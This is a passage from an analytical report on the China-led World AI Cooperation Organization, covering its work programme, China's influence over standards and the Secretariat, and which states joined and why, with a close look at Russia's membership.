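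Magliveras fears that WAICO would in that case amount to a bilateral arrangement. He presumes its organisers hope that the original signatories will ratify almost simultaneously and that many other states will accede soon after, but notes that neither is guaranteed. China could largely remove the problem by delaying the first real decisions until twenty or so signatories had ratified. The treaty's two-thirds rule would then give the other members considerable protection from the start.

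### The work programme

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. One is capacity building through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research. Another is the platform for matching supply and demand, which is also supposed to encourage industrial cooperation and open-source projects. The third is to help the United Nations play a larger part in AI governance.

Safety is one of the treaty's four purposes but not one of these priorities. The priorities could still include safety work, such as a course that teaches officials how to test a model before a hospital uses it. But the programme mainly aims to help countries that have too little AI, and so far it offers little to governments that are more worried about AI's dangers.

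Many founding members have good reason to worry about scarcity. A health ministry with few engineers gains more this year from people who can install and maintain a translation system than from a treaty on the most advanced models. The priorities also suit China, which can supply the courses and the systems.

China has already offered to train 5,000 people, according to Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), a summary for candidates in India's civil service exams. Split equally among the other 37 founding members, that would be about 135 places each. This could make a real difference to a small administration like Lesotho's, but much less to Brazil's or Indonesia's. Because the offer comes from China rather than WAICO's own budget, the Council may have no say in who attends or what they learn.

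The platform's stated aim in the treaty, as Magliveras summarizes it, is to match supply and demand among member states. For example, if Zambia's agriculture ministry wanted a system that identifies crop diseases from photographs, it could post a request, and companies or institutes in other member states could offer a product, a price and perhaps a loan. If few credible suppliers responded, the platform would be more a sales channel for them than a market. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so many of the offers for advanced systems would probably come from China. Zambia would have more choice if suppliers from outside the membership could also bid.

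### What China can influence without a vote

The country that hosts an international organisation controls who can attend its meetings in person. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its session to Geneva so that he could speak. It had a large membership and a second site with a conference hall. WAICO will have neither in its first years, and members who wanted to meet elsewhere would have to find the money and a building.

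Basing the Secretariat in Shanghai also gives China more ordinary advantages. Chinese officials, companies and universities will be a short journey away, while a delegation from Dominica must travel halfway around the world. The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every summer, gives Chinese firms an audience of visiting ministers.

The Secretariat's staff may matter more than its building. In most international organisations, the secretariat proposes the agenda and drafts the papers and guidelines, and busy delegations often make only minor changes to those drafts. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it. A Chinese head of the Secretariat would not prove that China runs WAICO, since officials of international organisations are supposed to serve all members. But if China also seconded many of the staff and kept paying their salaries, they would have an obvious reason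 to keep Beijing satisfied.

Technology also gives China influence. Chinese companies can offer open-weight models and the chips, cloud services and engineers to go with them. This influence doesn't depend on WAICO, since any government can already buy from Huawei or download a DeepSeek model. But through WAICO, China also helps to train the officials, introduces the suppliers and takes part in writing the standards that the purchases have to meet.

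### Will members adopt Chinese standards?

Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, wrote that WAICO's launch underscored Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, describes harmonising technical standards as one of WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves unresolved whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting standards that are in practice led by China.

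Some technical standards for AI are mundane, such as a format for describing a dataset, but others involve a judgement about values. A standard for testing chatbots, for example, has to define what counts as a harmful answer, and China's domestic rules count some political speech as harmful. A country that wants the dataset format but not that definition might receive both in a single package of software, tests and training materials.

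One way Chinese standards could spread through WAICO is by a Council decision. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But the function he summarises is to "align and coordinate" standards, which sounds more like recommending them than imposing them. If other members objected, China would need two-thirds of the votes. Members would also see such a decision coming and could organise against it.

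The less visible way needs no decision. Suppose a ministry sends ten officials to a course in Shanghai, where they learn on Chinese systems. Back home they recommend what they know, the ministry builds its services on those systems, and local companies write software that works with them. A few years later, the national standards agency has to choose an official standard and picks the one that most of the country's software already meets. Everyone may have acted sensibly, and the government may be happy with the outcome. But changing course would still be expensive, and the right to leave WAICO with a year's notice would not help, because the country would still have to replace the software.

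Chinese sources respond first by appealing to equality between states. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a study by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which contrasts a Chinese approach of open-source technology, sovereign equality and development with an American one of export controls and exclusive small groups. The summary also cites China's position at the UN that a small number of developed countries must not dictate global AI rules. Economic Daily adds that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance.

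Okolo and Raji, who have no stake in WAICO, reached much the same conclusion about representation in their work on Africa, Asia and Latin America, discussed earlier. A vote in WAICO is an improvement for a country that now follows AI rules written in Brussels or Washington. The treaty's commitment to sovereign equality also has substance, since it gives China no veto.

Equal votes address worries about Council decisions, but a government with an equal vote can still depend on China as its only affordable supplier. Open-weight models do more to reduce that dependence, because a country that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers, change it and keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. The country will still want newer versions and may not have the chips or engineers to manage alone, but it is much less exposed than if it relied on a service that the supplier can switch off from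 abroad. The leading American companies sell their strongest models as services of this kind.

Open membership limits China's control less than China suggests. China's position would weaken if other countries with strong AI industries joined, because members could compare suppliers and the Secretariat could recruit experts from several countries. If only countries without such industries join, they add votes that could go against China, but they also add customers for its technology.

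Adopting a Chinese standard would not by itself show that China is in control. Countries also adopt standards because they are cheap, clear and good enough, and a shared standard can help a small country sell its software abroad. A better test is whether members had a usable alternative and took part in the choice. WAICO's first recommendations will provide some evidence. The critics will have a good argument if the recommendations mostly translate Chinese national standards. Building on ISO standards, which experts from many countries negotiate, would be consistent with China's own 2025 Action Plan.

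The last section's test of independence is whether members could take and carry out a decision that the lead state opposes. For example, African members might propose that every supplier on the platform publish its full safety test results, and China might object because its companies would have to reveal too much. Under the treaty, the proposal passes if all 38 members attend and 27 vote in favour. But to carry it out, the Secretariat must write the detailed requirements, check what suppliers publish and remove those that refuse, some of which may be WAICO donors. Members would also have to accept losing any Chinese supplier that chose to leave the platform.

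China could pass this test by losing such a vote and still paying its contribution as usual, which would be more convincing than any statement about equality. It could prepare for that now by backing a Secretariat head from another country and offering its training places through the Council.

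## Who has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, who has not, and why?

The treaty lets the other members outvote China, but whether they ever would depends on who they are. It received 29 signatures on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In November the ministry's spokesman gave the total as 38 in remarks that Xinhua carried, but he didn't list the members, and the identity of the 38th is unclear.

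The table groups the other 37 by region, following SESEC, which counts Russia as Asian. The populations are rounded from United Nations estimates for 2025.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 2,490 |
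| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 550 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 260 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 20 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 3,320 |

### Nearly half of the world?

The 37 members have about 3.32 billion of the world's 8.23 billion people, or 40%. Their combined area is about 57 million square kilometres, roughly 42% of the land outside Antarctica. Both shares are lower than the "nearly half" that SESEC repeats from an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange. The unnamed 38th member can't bring the population share near half, because India is the only country outside the 37 with enough people to do that, and it hasn't joined.

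China has 43% of the members' combined population, and Russia has 30% of their combined land. The other 35 countries still have about 1.76 billion people, or 21% of the world's population, and 23% of its land, which is a lot of support for an organisation that China had proposed only a year earlier. But WAICO's 38 founding members are only a fifth of the UN's 193 member states.

Most of the 37 members are middle-income countries, and none belongs to the OECD. Only Brunei, Oman and Russia were high-income in the World Bank's July 2025 classification, and all three earn much of their money from oil and gas. The poorest members include Ethiopia, Mozambique, Sudan and Togo.

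Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, and lists Russia among them. The term is loose enough to include Russia, but Russia and Zambia probably face different problems with access to AI.

The countries' political systems vary more than their incomes. China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam are one-party states. In Brunei and Oman a monarch holds most of the power, and the military seized power in Myanmar and Sudan in 2021. On a fairly generous count, nine of the 37 are democracies: Brazil, Dominica, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. A stricter definition would exclude one or two, while a looser one might add Georgia or Serbia, where elections are contested but the ruling parties have put courts and media under growing pressure.

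The nine democracies have about 700 million people, roughly a fifth of the members' total. Their participation matters under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which gives special weight to the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but so far they have only signed. They would be a minority in the Council, and in a full meeting of 38 members they would need four allies to block a proposal.

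### Who is missing

No G7 country (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) has joined, and neither has India, the world's most populous country, or any member of the European Union. The list of 37 names also omits Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Many governments attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July without signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand is not among the 37 signatories, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the conference. He called for using AI against online fraud and human trafficking and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing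 intelligence, Caixin Global reported.

China had already found wider support for a less demanding group, the UN "Group of Friends" on building AI capacity, which it chairs with Zambia. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that the group has eighty members, counting countries and UN entities. Joining such a group places little burden on a government, whereas a treaty member has to pay annual contributions and may have to explain its membership to the United States.

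Governments seldom publish reasons for not joining an organisation, and neither India nor any G7 state appears to have done so here. The American reason is easy to infer, because the diplomatic part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is limited, as Basu notes, to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. An administration with that policy was unlikely to join a body that China founded and hosts.

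India's reasons for not joining probably have more to do with China than with AI. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020. India also wants to speak for developing countries itself. It hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and already belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which works with the OECD.

Some of the other absentees may be waiting. A country that stays out now can probably join later on much the same terms, and by then it will know what the contributions are and who runs the Secretariat. It gives up a say in the first rules but avoids annoying either great power for now. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South, so the Chinese government evidently doesn't regard all the absences as refusals.

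### Why governments signed

There was little public debate to show what the signatories wanted. Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony. In May, Basu wrote that developing countries were using Chinese AI products and attending Chinese seminars but had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later, 28 governments besides China's signed the treaty. Three motives seem plausible for the signatories: access to technology and training, a voice they lack elsewhere, and good relations with Beijing.

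The leaders who spoke in Shanghai talked a lot about access to AI. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. He offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a digital link with China under the Belt and Road Initiative. The office would bring Kazakhstan jobs and some influence over its neighbours' projects, even if WAICO achieved little elsewhere.

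Ethiopia's innovation ministry gave a vaguer reason, one that could apply to almost any technology agreement. It said membership reflected the country's growing commitment to AI and strengthened its partnerships abroad (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*).

Indonesia and Kazakhstan probably saw WAICO at least partly as an economic opportunity, judging by whom they sent to sign the agreement. Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan sent the deputy prime minister responsible for AI and digital development. But this is weak evidence, since Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers and presumably want technology too.

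China had attractive technology to show them. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked in the top three on one index of model performance and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on governance would gain little support without models like this.

However, the wish for access doesn't explain why some countries joined and others did not. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and China's 5,000 training places over five years are for developing countries in general, not just WAICO members. Chatham House reports that China plans to provide them through cooperation centres in forums such as the African Union and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN. Egypt belongs to the African Union and Thailand to ASEAN, so officials from both could presumably attend.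 If 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get about eight a year, which is not much of a reason to join a treaty organisation, particularly if a country can get the places without joining.

WAICO membership could become more valuable if China made its technology harder to get, because members might hope for better terms than outsiders. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. But there is no sign yet that China has promised WAICO members better terms.

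The second motive, a voice, fits Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa fairly well. All three belong to BRICS. Its leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, twenty days before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Guey and colleagues gave that statement the same orientation score as WAICO, +2, and the highest mark for emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. So these governments had endorsed an agenda much like WAICO's before the organisation existed. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) presents WAICO as a way to promote joint research and reduce inequalities in access.

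South Africa also had a more immediate grievance. In November 2025 President Trump said he would not invite it to the 2026 G20 summit, which the United States was due to host. An organisation where South Africa has a vote and no single member can exclude it must have looked more attractive after that.

But India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also belong to BRICS and are not among the 37 signatories. Agreeing that developing countries deserve more say over AI was evidently not enough to make a government sign. Some signatories also have a voice elsewhere. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI, where members take part on an equal footing, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

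Countries with ties to Beijing are more likely to have joined. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that China and Russia dominate, had ten members in 2025, and all except India have signed the WAICO treaty. Eight of the 14 countries that share a land border with China have signed, as have seven of the ten that clearly belong to BRICS (Saudi Arabia's status there is ambiguous). About one in five of all UN members have signed.

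Serbia is a good example of this motive. It has had a free trade agreement with China since 2024, and Chinese companies own its main copper mine and its largest steelworks, so its government has obvious reasons to sign when Beijing asks. Brazil and South Africa also trade more with China than with any other country, but so do many states that have not joined. Trade alone therefore explains little about which states join.

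Ties and access are hard to separate completely, because a close relationship with China is partly a way of getting loans, equipment and investment. Countries don't always need good relations with China to sign. Vietnam signed despite a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea, though it sent only its embassy's chargé d'affaires. Of the eight countries that signed in late July, six used diplomats already posted in Beijing. For some of these governments, signing may have been mainly a courtesy to a powerful partner.

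Ties to Beijing therefore seem to be the best predictor of which countries signed, and many of those countries hope to gain access. Too many countries want a voice for that to explain why 37 signed and over a hundred did not. How quickly governments ratify should be better evidence of their motives. A government that wants a say in the first budget and rules has a reason to ratify quickly, while one that signed as a courtesy can leave the treaty with its parliament for years.

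### The Tsinghua study and its predictions

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO's membership in June 2026, a month before the signing. They based these largely on the index they had built for their fifteen cases. With 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each family of principles, the formula is:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible result, which requires no points for sovereignty, development or openness and full points for both rights and safety, since 0 − (1 + 1) = −2. WAICO's +2 is harder to interpret because several combinations produce it. It could have full points for all three positive principles and half a point each for rights and safety, or full points for two of them, half a point for the third and half a point for safety alone.

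The index has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than zero. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is also open to every state and gets the top mark for development, scores +1. The study's main finding is that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine open membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. But the 2023 initiative scores +1.5, only half a point above UNESCO's text. Half a point is the smallest possible difference in the coding of a single principle, so another coder could easily have grouped UNESCO's text with the other two.

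Guey and colleagues are probably right in the narrower sense that no earlier organisation was devoted to AI governance in general, open to all states without a test of values, and mainly concerned with development. UNESCO mostly does other things, and its recommendation is about ethics and gives human rights a central place. The International Telecommunication Union also has nearly universal membership and works on the digital divide, but it is a technical agency of the United Nations.

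They also considered whether WAICO might become a competitor to Western groups, a complement to the United Nations, or a place where developing countries coordinate their positions. They favour the last, which they call "a caucus with an address". Basu similarly expects China to use WAICO to build agreement before UN debates. The membership fits this reading, although a caucus that includes Brazil, Iran and Russia may have trouble agreeing on much beyond access to technology.

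One of the three predictions was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. The membership list supports this, since none of the 37 members is in the OECD and 34 are outside GPAI. The prediction wasn't very risky, because when the paper came out, reports were already circulating about which regions China's invitees came from.

Another was that the founding arrangements would impose no political or values-based condition on members. The treaty confirms this too, although the Council could still apply an unwritten political condition to applicants. None of the 37 members recognises Taiwan, so an application from Paraguay, which has diplomatic relations with Taiwan and not with Beijing, would be a good test.

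The remaining prediction was that WAICO and GPAI would have few members in common. GPAI has 46 members, according to the OECD. They are the OECD's own members, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, plus Malta and Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also among WAICO's 37 members. If membership of the two groups were unrelated, one would expect about nine countries to belong to both (37 × 46 ÷ 193).

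The prediction holds, but Guey and colleagues' explanation for it is only half right. They wrote that a small overlap would reflect states sorting themselves onto opposite sides rather than formal exclusion. That is true of the rich countries, which could have applied to WAICO and did not. It is much less clear for WAICO's members, because GPAI restricts who can join. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, play an active part in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. It also needs the consensus of the existing members. Lesotho might struggle to supply the experts, and it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to admit Cuba or Iran.

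GPAI applies its values test somewhat flexibly. GPAI (2026) repeated that it wants to expand "on the basis of shared values" in the same statement that welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. If Saudi Arabia can pass, the values test alone can't be keeping out Kenya or Indonesia, which may not have applied.

The overlap between GPAI and WAICO is small almost entirely because no OECD country has joined WAICO. Three of GPAI's eight members outside the OECD (38%) have signed the WAICO treaty, compared with 34 of the 147 UN members (23%) that belong to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Eight countries are too few to prove much, but there is no sign in these numbers that GPAI membership discourages governments from joining WAICO.

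### Countries in both camps

Only some of the groups that share members with WAICO are strictly American-led. Kazakhstan and Kenya are the clearest cases of countries in both a Chinese-led and an American-led group. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and Pax Silica. Kenya signed the WAICO treaty and was one of the ten founding members of the American-led International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Four more WAICO members have joined Western-led projects that no single government runs. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in GPAI, and Serbia hosted GPAI's summit in December 2024. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, in September 2024, alongside the United States and Britain. It signed the WAICO treaty less than two years later.

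These six countries have about 320 million people, or 17% of WAICO's total population excluding China. Most members have no such link, so the idea of two camps is partly right. It fits the two lead states and their closest partners. No G7 country is in WAICO, and China and Russia are in neither GPAI nor Pax Silica. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as the first organisation to anchor a second pole in AI governance, and that description is accurate for these countries.

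Dividing the world into WAICO and GPAI members leaves out more than half of its countries. WAICO's 37 named members and GPAI's 46 come to 80 different countries, so 113 members of the United Nations are in neither group. About two billion people live in those 113 countries, which include Bangladesh, Egypt, Nigeria and the Philippines.

The countries in both camps seem to have joined both deliberately. Basu observes that developing countries are wary of ideological quarrels and deal with China, the European Union and the United States at once to pursue their own digital goals. Kenya can learn to test models with American and British experts and send officials to a course in Shanghai in the same year. A government that works with both camps will usually get better terms than one that has committed to only one.

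Countries can easily belong to both groups at present because neither requires much of its members. WAICO's treaty doesn't forbid members to join other bodies, and Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding. Belonging to both would become harder if one side set conditions. For example, the United States might offer Kazakhstan advanced chips only if no Chinese company can use the data centre that houses them, while WAICO's platform invites the same data centre to serve users across Central Asia. Kazakhstan would then have to turn down one of the offers, and its choice would be better evidence of whether two blocs exist than the fact that it signed both documents.

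## What does Russia's membership imply?

Kazakhstan and Kenya joined WAICO while remaining in American-led groups, but Russia did not belong to any. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has used AI in the war, so its membership is the hardest to reconcile with WAICO's promise to address the risks of AI collectively. How much this matters depends partly on what Russia wants from the organisation and partly on how capable Russia's AI is.

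### What Russian officials want

Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, signed for Russia, according to Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026). Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of President Vladimir Putin's administration, led the delegation to Shanghai, which also included diplomats and people from the leading Russian AI companies. RIA Novosti's *Орешкин рассказал, чего ожидает Россия от новой организации по ИИ* (2026) reported that he hoped WAICO would run concrete projects with measurable results and not be just a "discussion club".

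Russia's clearest motive is commercial. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, said that taking part would help promote Russian products and expertise in foreign markets. He also said that Russia wants transparent rules for "extraterritorial" technologies, presumably meaning services that companies run from abroad. Oreshkin said in Shanghai that Russian platforms with AI services already work in dozens of countries, according to RT's *Орешкин: российские ИИ-решения внедряются в десятках стран* (2026).

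Officials also complain about sanctions. Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that Russia rejects attempts by "some capitals" to impose their standards and use unilateral sanctions to cut developing countries off from training data, computing power and hardware. He compared the technology policies of certain countries to the East India Companies. Russia itself faces far heavier technology sanctions than most developing countries do.

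The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, was more modest. She called WAICO an "additional mechanism" for building developing countries' capacity, and listed it alongside the UN, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the International Telecommunication Union as a place to coordinate positions, Xinhua reported. None of these officials proposed that WAICO limit what developers may build.

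### How strong is Russian AI?

Russia's best-known large language models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. In remarks carried by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄总统办公厅：俄中向世界开放AI技术 西方则相反* (2026), Oreshkin said that GigaChat is open-weight, like the Chinese models. Sber did publish the weights of a 702-billion-parameter version in November 2025.

Oreshkin's larger claims are harder to believe. In July he said that Russia and China had achieved the most outstanding results in AI, according to Govorit Moskva's *Орешкин: Россия обладает самыми современными технологиями ИИ* (2026). Prime's *Россия входит в тройку лидеров по суверенности ИИ* (2026) reported that in September he put Russia among the top three countries for AI sovereignty, meaning control over its own technology. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United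 States in 2024, 15 from China and none from Russia. That year Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI, behind Brazil and India. Russia's control over its AI technology is also only partial, since Yandex started training one of its main 2025 models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Alimov himself told RIA Novosti that no state can develop and deploy AI entirely on its own.

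Computing power is the main constraint on Russian AI. In February 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia, including chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia stopped selling there, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. The most powerful Russian machine on the public TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2025 was still Yandex's Chervonenkis, built in 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. The American company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with 100,000 of the newer H100 chips. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 can do a little over three times as many calculations per second as an A100 when training a model, so the xAI site had about 200 times the capacity of Chervonenkis.

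That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the sanctions, because companies don't have to report their machines to TOP500 and chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each held eight chips as fast as an H100, the servers would have had about 18 times the capacity of Chervonenkis, but less than a tenth of that of xAI's site. The largest American data centres have grown a great deal since then. On 1 December 2026 Oreshkin said that Russia should stay out of the "insane" race of AI budgets, according to Mironov's *Орешкин выступил против гонки бюджетов в сфере ИИ* (2026). He argued that Western companies had entered it without knowing how they would earn the money back. He may be right, but Russia could hardly afford to enter the race anyway.

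The United States and China seem to agree that Russia is not essential to managing frontier AI. Within a week of the WAICO signing, Kommersant's *Шанхайская симфония* (2026) reported that the two governments planned September talks, without Russia, on the risks of the most advanced models.

Russia matters more as a military user of AI. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself, using a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor. The agency is on the other side of the war, but if its report is right, a country doesn't need frontier models to use AI dangerously. WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI, so the organisation has no power to discuss Russia's military AI.

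Russia has already been useful to China as a diplomatic ally. It was the second country known to accept the treaty, which needs three ratifications, and it has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

### Exclusion from Western bodies

Russia lost its place in most Western-led bodies over Ukraine, well before those bodies began serious work on AI. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other G8 members cancelled a summit planned for Sochi and met without Russia as the G7. The OECD put Russia's membership application on hold the same month and closed it in February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion. The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022.

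These decisions later kept Russia out of most of the work on AI rules, including the G7's code of conduct. The Council of Europe's committee on the AI convention first met in April 2022, three weeks after the expulsion, so Russia had no part in drafting the convention and can join only if all the existing parties agree to invite it. Russia is also outside GPAI and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain did not invite it to the summit at Bletchley Park.

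Russia is still included in some international work on AI. It endorsed the G20's AI principles as a member in 2019, and it belongs to UNESCO, which adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But it has lost influence even in bodies where it remains a member. In 2022, members of the International Telecommunication Union elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

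### How Russia votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on AI don't bind anyone, but the votes are good evidence of what a government would support in another organisation.

| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Against |
| March 2024 | American proposal on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote taken | Did not object |
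| July 2024 | Chinese proposal on AI capacity building | No vote taken | Did not object |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Against |
| December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159–2–5 | Against |
| August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No vote taken | Did not object |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's members | 117–2–2 | For |

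Russia accepts resolutions on civilian AI, whoever proposes them, and opposes those on military AI. It argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that any talks belong in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so Russia can block them. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and it and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the Panel's members.

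In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, a broad UN declaration whose annex on digital cooperation called for the scientific panel on AI. The amendment would have added that the UN may not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, asked the General Assembly to set the amendment aside, and it did so by 143 votes to 7.

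Russia would probably support training, open-source projects and easier access to hardware in WAICO, and oppose anything that let outsiders examine a member's systems. It couldn't block such a proposal alone, since the Council can decide by a two-thirds vote, and it couldn't count on the other members to help. On all three resolutions on autonomous weapons, Belarus was the only other WAICO signatory to vote no.

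### Is WAICO simply open to everyone?

On the most favourable reading, Russia is a member because any state may join. This assumes that the treaty sets no political condition for membership and that the Council will not add one when applying it. The first assumption is true, and Chinese and Russian officials have both endorsed the second. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry invited more countries to join in October, and Oreshkin said that AI must not become a closed club or a new line of global division, according to Aleshin's *Орешкин: искусственный интеллект должен оставаться доступным для всех стран* (2026).

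But admitting a close partner is weak evidence of openness. An application from Ukraine would test Russia's commitment to openness, as one from Paraguay would test China's. Ukraine recognises Beijing and not Taiwan, so China would have no obvious objection of its own. If the Council admitted Ukraine over a Russian protest, that would be strong evidence that WAICO is open, but if it left the application unanswered for two years, the treaty's generous wording would be little reason to think so.

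### Is it an anti-Western bloc?

Some Russian media present WAICO as a counterweight to the West. Izvestia's *Разумный союз* (2026) has a neutral headline, but its browser-tab title calls WAICO an AI alliance "as a counterweight to the West". Shadaev's ministry helps fund the newspaper's website. Sputnik's English-language *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) contrasts the Russian and Chinese vision with control by a small group of Western governments and technology companies.

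To be a bloc, though, WAICO would need members who share an opposition to the West and act on it together. A rough measure of shared opposition is the General Assembly's vote on 2 March 2022 on a resolution deploring Russia's aggression against Ukraine, which passed by 141 votes to 5. Of the 36 known WAICO signatories besides Russia, 13 voted for the resolution, 17 abstained, five did not vote and one, Belarus, voted against. So 36% of them voted in favour, compared with 82% of the countries outside WAICO. Nearly half of the 35 countries that abstained have since signed the WAICO treaty.

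The large gap supports a weaker version of the claim, which is that WAICO has attracted countries that don't want to side with the West against Russia. Few of them sided with Russia either, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya condemned the invasion. Many of the abstainers say they want to stay out of great-power quarrels, and a bloc would draw them into one.

The Council can't yet meet, so it has no record of members acting together. China's ambassador in Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, wrote about the position China and Russia share on AI governance in a Russian newspaper article that Xinhua reprinted, but agreement between two governments doesn't show that all 38 form a bloc. The claim would be much stronger if members began to vote together at the UN against Western proposals on AI, or if WAICO's standards shut out Western suppliers for no technical reason.

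### Is Russia escaping isolation?

This reading is about Russia's motives rather than WAICO's purpose, so it is compatible with either of the other two readings. It assumes that Russia lacks partners or technology, that WAICO can supply some of what it lacks, and that Russia joined for that reason.

WAICO connects Russia with countries outside its existing groups. Only 12 of the 36 other known signatories belong to BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where Russia already meets them regularly. The other 24 include ten African countries and several in Southeast Asia, where Russian companies hope to sell. Moscow has also been trying to become a meeting place for AI policy. Alimov invited his Chinese counterpart to a digital forum there in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *俄副外長與中國同行討論人工智能領域合作* (2026), and Russia plans to host a high-level AI meeting in 2027. Russia also accepted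 the treaty within about four months, when most signatories had taken no further step.

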